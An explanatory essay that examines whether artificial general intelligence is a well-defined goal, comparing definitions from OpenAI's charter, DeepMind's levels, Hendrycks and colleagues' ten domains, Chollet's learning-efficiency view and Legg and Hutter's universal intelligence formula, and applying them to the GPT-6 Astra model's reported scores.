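# Is artificial general intelligence a well-defined goal, and would a maximally general system solve the problems people care about?

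## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can handle a very wide range of problems, often judged against human abilities. Several companies say they are building one. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter, and in September 2026 it said that AGI might have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports that claim and adds that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment.

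Critics doubt that the term "artificial general intelligence" has a definite meaning. They also argue that making a system broader makes it worse at particular jobs, and that a machine built to be general for its own sake might produce answers that people cannot use or follow. Critics usually raise these objections together, as if they were one argument, but they are separate claims, and evidence that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

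### Models, training and benchmarks

Most current AI is built on a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A very large number of adjustable values, called weights, determine what the function does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers set the weights, a process called training. They feed the model examples from a huge collection of text, images or sound. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm changes the weights a little to improve its performance, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The model picks up patterns such as the rules of grammar or the capital of Peru from the data, without a programmer writing them in.

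Developers build large models in stages. The first is pre-training, which uses the largest and most varied data, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad background knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen task or kind of behaviour. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images, or have people rate its answers and reward the kind they prefer. The previous edition of the survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares fine-tuning to teaching a student through practice and feedback. Developers then combine one or more models with other software, such as web access and filters for harmful content, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains models such as GPT-5.

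A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI systems. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and by late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on it. Such a score measures how well a model answers those questions under test conditions, and the model may not do as well in an office or a clinic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests than in real use, partly because some models' training data included the test questions and partly because many tests cover a narrow set of tasks. It also describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system may do very well on a difficult benchmark and fail at something basic.

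### A chess program and a language model

A chess program takes in a position and returns a move. Its designers can devote all their effort, and all the machine's computing time, to that one task, so it can play very well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human player. But such a program cannot accept a request for a recipe. It is a specialised system, meaning that its makers designed or trained it for one task or one family of tasks. Games attracted AI researchers early because the rules of a game limit its scope, which makes it a better first object of study than the full complexity of reality, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

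A language model also starts from a single training task, predicting the next word in a passage of text, but this task requires broad knowledge. To guess the next word of a court judgment, a physics textbook and a family quarrel, a model needs grammar and considerable knowledge of law, physics and families. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, argues that the set of things a user can ask of such a model "becomes open-ended". The two kinds of system therefore differ in generality, the breadth of problems on which a system performs well or can learn to perform well, rather than in the number of tasks used to train them.

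Generality is distinct from level of ability, so a very general system could, in principle, be poor at everything it attempts. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

The boundary between specialised and general systems is also less firm than chess suggests. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, lists protein structure prediction as an example of narrow AI. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise treat AlphaFold, the best-known program for that job, as a model example of a specialised system. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such programs to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing cyclic peptides (short,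 ring-shaped chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins). These sources disagree about whether those jobs count as one task or several, not about what the software does. For reasons like this, some researchers prefer a scale to a two-way split. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, reports one proposal with five levels of generality, ranked by the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

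### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" dates back to at least 1997, when Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about future arms races. He meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. They had to be able to do tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

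The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the phrase popular some years before he heard of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011) explains in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors disliked "strong AI" because they thought its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting label for a machine like the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's account of the term gives 2007.

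The term "artificial general intelligence" was meant to contrast with "narrow AI", meaning systems for single tasks. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, it caught on among computer scientists frustrated with their field's narrow focus. The contrast directs researchers away from single-task programs, but it doesn't define when they have reached the goal. Goertzel called "general" problematic, because no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and he thought "intelligence" was rather poorly defined too. The meaning has since drifted further. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now use the term mean an intelligence well above the human level, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

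### Which problems count, and how much

To call one system more general than another, or simply better, a person has to have some collection of problems in mind. A task distribution makes that collection explicit. It is a set of problems together with the weight given to each. If a system's performance on problem *i* is *pᵢ*, and the weight of that problem is *wᵢ*, with all the weights adding up to 1, then the system's overall score is

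w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In an invented example, two systems are scored on choosing chess moves, answering customers' letters and summarising medical notes. A chess program scores 100 on the first task and 0 on the other two. A language model scores 40, 70 and 70. With equal weights, the chess program averages 33 and the language model 60. But a chess club might put 80% of the weight on chess and 10% on each of the other tasks, and then the chess program would lead by 80 to 46, although neither system has changed.

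The weights can reflect, for example, how often a problem turns up, what people would pay to have it solved, or how much harm it does while unsolved. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work". *Defining AI Agents* reports a broader requirement, that the tasks have social, economic or artistic value in the real world. The broadest option is to include every problem that a computer could in principle face, but most of these would interest nobody. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their own proposed target to tasks that have "utility", to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless ones, but they leave others to decide what counts as utility.

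An average also hides how evenly a system performs. A system that scores 60 on every task and a system that scores 100 on six tasks in ten and 0 on the rest have the same mean under equal weights, but most people would call the first more general. An average of present skill does not capture the ability to learn either. An essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *is generality just a bag of capabilities*, compares a system that has 1,000 separate skills and cannot transfer any of them with a system that has 100 skills it can apply to slightly unfamiliar problems. The essay concludes that the system with fewer skills may end up more useful if it can keep extending them, using each new problem as a step to the next, and that otherwise the 1,000 skills may be worth more.

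### Three separate claims

Some critics say AGI is not a well-defined goal, meaning that its statement is not precise enough for informed people to agree whether a given system meets it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. People also disagree about whether existing systems qualify. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that the language models of the time had reached AGI, while *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports a consensus, as of March 2026, that nobody had. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that focusing on such a contested idea undermines researchers' ability to choose effective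 goals.

To refute the claim that AGI is not a well-defined goal, someone would have to state a definition, attach a test to it, and show that informed people who apply the test separately to the same systems reach the same verdict. The goal could be well defined even if every current system failed the test or the goal were not worth reaching. The claim would be partly refuted if each laboratory had its own exact definition but no two matched. Each laboratory would then have a definite goal, but listeners would still learn very little from the public phrase "building AGI".

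The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds a stronger version of this view, which agreement on a test would not answer. In a post discussed in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she likens general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. On her view, the concept refers to nothing real, and a richer scientific account explains the same things better. Refuting her would require evidence that the concept of general intelligence explains something that a list of separate abilities does not.

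One objection to generality is that pursuing it could lower performance on the tasks people need done, or divert money and attention from them. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that because resources are finite, energy devoted to learning a limited set of tasks will achieve more on those tasks than the same energy spread over everything. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Stuart Armstrong, in his 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, had already wondered whether the most effective AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming narrow talent.

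A fair test of the performance half of the complaint would give a general system and a set of specialists comparable budgets of data, computing power and money, then compare them on a wide range of useful tasks. That half would fail if the general system matched or beat the specialists throughout. A general model that won with a thousand times the budget would not show that breadth can be had without losing efficiency. *is generality just a bag of capabilities* argues that the general system might win because it can share what it learns across fields and avoid learning the same thing twice, assuming that its upkeep costs less than that of all the narrow systems together. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on how to classify a model that sends each query to a different specialised part of itself, because Goldfeder and colleagues count such a model as evidence for specialisation.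 The focus half would fail if people who used a general system to do a particular job finished it as soon, and as well, as people who set out to build for that job alone.

The complaint about unusable results concerns super-generality, meaning generality far beyond the human range, sought for its own sake. Such a system might reach conclusions that people have no use for or cannot understand. The first worry arises because people care about very few of all possible problems. The second goes back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud describes the idea that self-improving machines could set off "an explosion of intelligence that transcends our understanding". Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check a system's output. A legible result can still be useless, such as the sum of two random thousand-digit numbers. A useful result can also be illegible,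 as when a bridge stands for a century on calculations that no engineer can follow.

The two worries need different refutations. The worry about uselessness would fail if people could direct a very general system at their own problems, by instruction or fine-tuning, and got usable answers as often as they do from a system with narrower aims. The worry about understanding would fail if systems stayed legible as the range of problems grew. A defender of AGI could also reply that no one is seeking super-generality. *is generality just a bag of capabilities* observes that hardly anybody argues that generality is valuable apart from the abilities it is supposed to bring. If that is right, the complaint might be true of a super-general system but irrelevant to the projects people are actually pursuing.

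The three claims are independent. Even if every laboratory adopted one exact test for AGI, breadth might still reduce performance. If general models beat every specialist system on an equal budget, the objection about performance would fail, but the objection about definition would still hold if the term remained hopelessly vague. A system that lost no performance through its breadth could still produce a synthesis that no chemist can follow, while a mediocre general system might produce explanations in plain English.

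People can test the other two claims even if AGI has no definite meaning, because those claims are about generality. To measure generality, they must first specify which problems count and how much. Otherwise the chess club and the office with letters to answer will keep disagreeing about which system is better, and each will be right about its own work.

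## What the definitions of AGI ask for

A definition of AGI has to specify which problems count and how well a system must do on them. Much of the argument relies on four definitions, which differ enough that a system could meet the first and fail the other three.

### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must both be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing every action. The charter doesn't specify which kinds of paid work to count, whether to weight them by wages or perhaps by hours, or which workers to compare the system with. A tester would have to make those choices before checking whether the system beats the workers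 on more than half of the total.

The list of tasks also keeps changing. Togelius (2025), a computer scientist writing on his blog, observes that travel agents and car mechanics have the same job titles as 45 years ago but do quite different work. A tester could limit the list to the tasks that are valuable this year, but then "AGI" would mean something else next year. If the tester required the system to also handle every task that becomes valuable later, nobody could confirm that it had passed, because some of those tasks do not exist yet.

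The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, rejects economic definitions altogether because they mix facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition. For example, if a system made translation almost free, translation would become a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the system's skill at it would count for less.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

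In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. It has two dimensions (quoted in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues). Performance is how a system compares with humans on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. The scale starts at "No AI" and "Emerging". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert system at the 90th and a Virtuoso system at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

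Suppose a system drafts contracts better than 95% of lawyers, prepares tax returns better than 60% of accountants and plans deliveries better than 30% of dispatchers. If these were the only tasks and "most" meant more than half, the system would be Competent but not Expert, because it passes the 50th percentile on two of the three tasks and the 90th on only one.

A system can also rank high on a single task. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the scale in which a general system must perform a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities make a system more general but do not require them. They also do not consider how a system gets its results. Morris told Scientific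 American that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition". By that definition, the systems of about 2024 had reached only Emerging AGI.

The weak point in Morris and colleagues' definition is the word "general", which they treat as a yes-or-no property. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of breadth instead. A tester would still have to decide which tasks to include before calculating any percentile.

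### Ten parts of an educated mind

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do supply a list. To count as AGI on their definition, a system must at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and the depth of its skills. They take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. It yields ten domains worth 10 points each, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. These are the points they gave two OpenAI models:

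| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

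*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the domains with the psychologists' model and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and smell.

The equal weights have drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term storage. Its speed earns it 9 points, but Reynolds doubts that an AI that can't retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Marcus, who signed the paper that proposed the weights, calls them fairly arbitrary.

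The complaint is sound for scores in the middle of the range, where the weights change how close a system looks to AGI. That matters a good deal for headlines, but the weights cannot change whether a system reaches 100%. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, and a mean of ten capped scores reaches 100% only when all ten are at their maximum. A system with perfect marks elsewhere and no long-term storage would score 90%.

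Marcus's other worry, that developers can game the benchmarks behind the score, is harder to answer. The fixed list of domains gives some protection. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition because nobody can quietly narrow the ten domains after seeing a system's results. But the paper also finds that Hendrycks and colleagues never state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it.

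Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Its replacement also has ten parts, including attention and social cognition. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that a system would have to match the median of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on all ten. The 2025 score used a "well-educated adult" for comparison, and DeepMind's own earlier scale used skilled adults.

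### How fast a system learns

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, thinks that all such tallies measure the wrong thing. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two programs play a new card game equally well, but one learned it in ten games and the other in ten million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. His reason, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, is that with enough training data a developer can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason.

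ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules, guess the aim and then reach it. A system that needs fewer actions to do this has learned the game from less experience. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among the people who finished.

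### Two axes and three tests

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is which tasks the definition covers: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

They then set three requirements for a definition. It must be feasible, so that the goal is not impossible in theory; internally consistent, so that whatever it calls general really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They judge that all four definitions fail.

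| Definition | Doing or learning | Scope | Where Goldfeder and colleagues fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Doing | Important human tasks (paid work) | Consistency, assessability |
| Morris and colleagues | Doing | Human tasks, mostly non-physical | Feasibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Doing | Human cognitive tasks | Consistency |
| Chollet | Learning | Skills within human reach | Consistency |

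The feasibility objection extends their argument from finite resources to infinitely many tasks, which would leave almost no resources for each. It is a serious objection to universal intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of performance over every computable environment. It is much weaker against the definition from Morris and colleagues, whose Competent level requires only median skill on most of a wide range of tasks, which is a large but finite amount of work.

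Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning because they think these are easier to assess. Speed of adaptation is an obvious metric, whereas a definition based on what a system can do leads to an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They are probably right about the charter's definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues fixed their list in advance. A learning test also needs a list, since somebody has to choose the unfamiliar tasks and decide what counts as speed.

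### Whether a human standard can be general

Goldfeder and colleagues most often criticise definitions of AGI for being inconsistent. They argue that human abilities are a narrow set that evolution happened to favour, so a definition that takes humans as its standard does not describe general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence.

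Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about humans, their charge assumes that "general" means "covering everything". People rarely use the word that way. A general practitioner doesn't treat animals, for example, but the title isn't contradictory because people know which range of problems it covers. An AI system can likewise be general relative to a stated set of tasks, and critics of that set can then say which tasks are missing.

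Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quarrelling over semantics. They answer that semantics are extremely important when people define the end goal of a whole field. They warn that researchers who mistake human breadth for generality may settle for imitating humans, which is too small an aim, and may misjudge how to build what they want. This is a fair warning about choosing a target, but it does not show that the definitions contradict themselves. If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their goal "parity with a well-educated adult", the complaint about consistency would no longer apply, but every domain, weight and score would stay the same.

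The first two requirements also conflict. A definition that covers literally everything fails as infeasible, and one that covers less fails as not truly general, so no definition that keeps the word "general" could pass both. The verdicts in the table are therefore a stronger argument for dropping the word than for rejecting the goals people have attached to it.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

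OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the four definitions do not agree about it.

Under OpenAI's own charter, AGI must be highly autonomous and outperform humans at most paid work. Astra can fill in forms, update records, and install and troubleshoot software, largely on its own once it has a goal. Business Standard reports its scores on three tests of such work: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which involves automating multi-step workflows. On OSWorld 2.0, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40. This is clear progress towards autonomy. But the scores do not compare Astra with working people, and they cover only work at a computer, while the charter's wording doesn't exclude jobs such as nursing or roofing.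 The scores do not establish that Astra outperforms humans at most paid work, and its AutomationBench result makes that look doubtful.

Morris and colleagues' scale compares systems with people by percentile, so the percentage of tasks Astra completed isn't enough to place it on the scale. Astra would be about level with skilled office workers if they also completed only 40% of AutomationBench, but far behind them if they completed 95%.

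OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but this adds nothing to the ten-domain score because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. The long-term storage of new information matters more, because GPT-5 scored zero there. A system must score full marks in that domain to meet the definition, however good its mathematics becomes.

Under Chollet's approach, the verdict depends on the test set-up. A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the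 Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is the one to use for comparing models. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is meaningless, and TNW admits that it did this when it compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness,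 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

It is debatable which of Astra's two scores should decide whether it learns as a human does. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra falls well short of that. But a person playing the games remembers the last few moves without having to write them down, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions under which people played. A judge rating the model alone will probably prefer the Standard score, while one rating the whole system, including its memory software, will probably prefer the Provider Adapter score.

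The phrase "as efficiently as a human" also leaves open whether to measure efficiency in actions or money. Astra meets the standard on actions, since in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort it needed fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It falls far short on cost, because ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses, and the money spent on the 99.9% run would have bought roughly 1,470 human attempts.

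ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI on the basis of either score. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect result would not prove AGI, because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations people face.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* in early 2026 that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for strong performance in each. They do not require perfection, a body, a human-like design or mastery of everything, since no individual human has mastered everything. They say language models have passed the first tier of evidence, which is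 about the level of a Turing test, and the second, which includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The third tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve.

This verdict and the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 both take an individual human as the standard. They differ largely because long-term memory makes up a fifth of the Hendrycks score and is not on Johnson's list of areas. Chen and colleagues also hold that autonomy adds nothing to intelligence, but OpenAI's charter requires it, so a system could fully satisfy Chen and colleagues and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

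Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used a much odder standard in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to "start, grow, and run a successful technology company" (as quoted in Keegan, *Jensen Huang*) worth $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had been achieved, then observed that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he describes an app that many people use for a couple of months before it dies away, so a single lucky fad would meet this definition. He also puts the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

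In September, after Astra's launch, Huang again declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus's objection that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions". Marcus has his own ten-point definition and says Astra meets one or two of the points.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he said he believed the model met the bar, and that people looking back in a few years might pick it as the moment AGI was created. The obvious bar is OpenAI's charter, but Brockman did not compare the model with human workers in these remarks, and OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim. When he reposted Huang's statement, he wrote that the era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", which makes the claim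 hard to test against any definition. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

The term has also had legal consequences for OpenAI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company's for-profit arm in 2019, it became the preferred partner for commercialising every model OpenAI developed up to AGI, but not AGI itself. Kahn recounts that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit reportedly had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore have excluded the most valuable product from the deal by declaring it AGI.

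In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI. The Information later reported that the contract from that year defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is the easiest of the definitions here to assess, because accountants can measure profits, although "could generate" is open to dispute. It is also perhaps the least connected to intelligence. Marcus notes that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI. A company might also build a system that meets Chollet's and Hendrycks's definitions and lose money on it. As of March 2026, OpenAI did not expect to break even until 2030.

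### A vague destination and a clear direction

A research field may not need as exact a goal as a contract does. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defends the term "AGI" by arguing that a vague destination can still set a clear direction from far away. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a LessWrong post, extends the comparison to a holiday in New York. Travellers who are far away don't need to agree on whether they mean the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, because the way there is the same. Once they are in Times Square, "Let's go to New York!" no longer helps them decide where to go.

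This seems a good account of why the phrase was useful in 2005. AI then meant separate programs for tasks like reading postcodes and catching card fraud, and every definition of AGI described something clearly different. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, agrees that the term used to be useful, but describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People once hoped that systems would meet all the definitions at about the same time, but because their abilities are so uneven, systems now meet some definitions while falling far short of others. She would drop the term and name particular milestones instead, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

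The LessWrong post draws a stronger conclusion, that so much disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is itself a sign of being close. That doesn't follow, because people could also disagree if the term didn't refer to anything real, which is roughly what Shannon Vallor believes about general intelligence. The defence also works only while the different definitions call for the same work. A laboratory that follows the charter now has reason to work on office software, one that follows Hendrycks and colleagues should work on long-term memory, and one that follows Chollet should try to build systems that learn more from less experience.

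## Measuring intelligence over every possible environment

Each of those definitions relies on somebody's choice of tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid making such a choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote a formula that widens the range as far as they thought reasonable, to every environment a computer could simulate. If the formula works, general intelligence has an exact meaning that does not depend on wages, exams or the abilities of a well-educated adult.

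### The formula

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will change its guess after enough rounds.

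The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
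- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter limit total reward because the usual ways of adding up rewards over time need a setting for how much a reward today is worth compared with one next year. They rejected such a setting because they wanted a single definition, "not a range of definitions that vary according to a free parameter".

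There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. This follows Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the sequence, but it gives 58 next. On an intelligence test 10 is the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity. Because the weights are not uniform, the measure is not subject to the No Free Lunch theorem, by which all methods do equally well on a uniform average over all problems.

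Specialised systems do badly on this measure. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described an ideal agent, called AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the measure. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment in the set, weighted by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as combining reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, with Ray Solomonoff's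 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's method predicts how a sequence will continue by combining all the programs that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter ones.

Nobody can compute an agent's exact score or AIXI's exact choices. To be sure of having found the shortest program for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which. Even if K were computable, AIXI would need an impractical amount of calculation to weigh all those futures. A reduced version called AIXItl considers only programs up to a set length and running time. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) calls it "completely infeasible to implement in practice".

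Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice they run a batch of statistical tests. A tester could similarly generate environments at random, run the agent in each and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test this way "is not straightforward". The reply still seems fair, since an approximate score would be good enough for most purposes. Someone would also have to choose a pass mark, because the formula doesn't specify what score makes a system AGI. But the definition itself has a deeper problem than these difficulties of measurement.

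### Two agents and two reference machines

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore calculate K on a "reference machine", which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). There are infinitely many such machines, and each amounts to a different programming language.

Suppose that agents A and B do equally well everywhere except in two environments. A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while B can expect 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 2 bits and 5 bits long. Their weights are 2^(−2), or 1/4, and 2^(−5), or 1/32, so they add the following amounts to the scores:

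A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32 ≈ 0.231

B: 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/32 ≈ 0.078

On another machine, the second environment might have a shorter description, so that the lengths are 5 bits and 2 bits. B then leads 0.231 to 0.078, though neither agent's behavior has changed.

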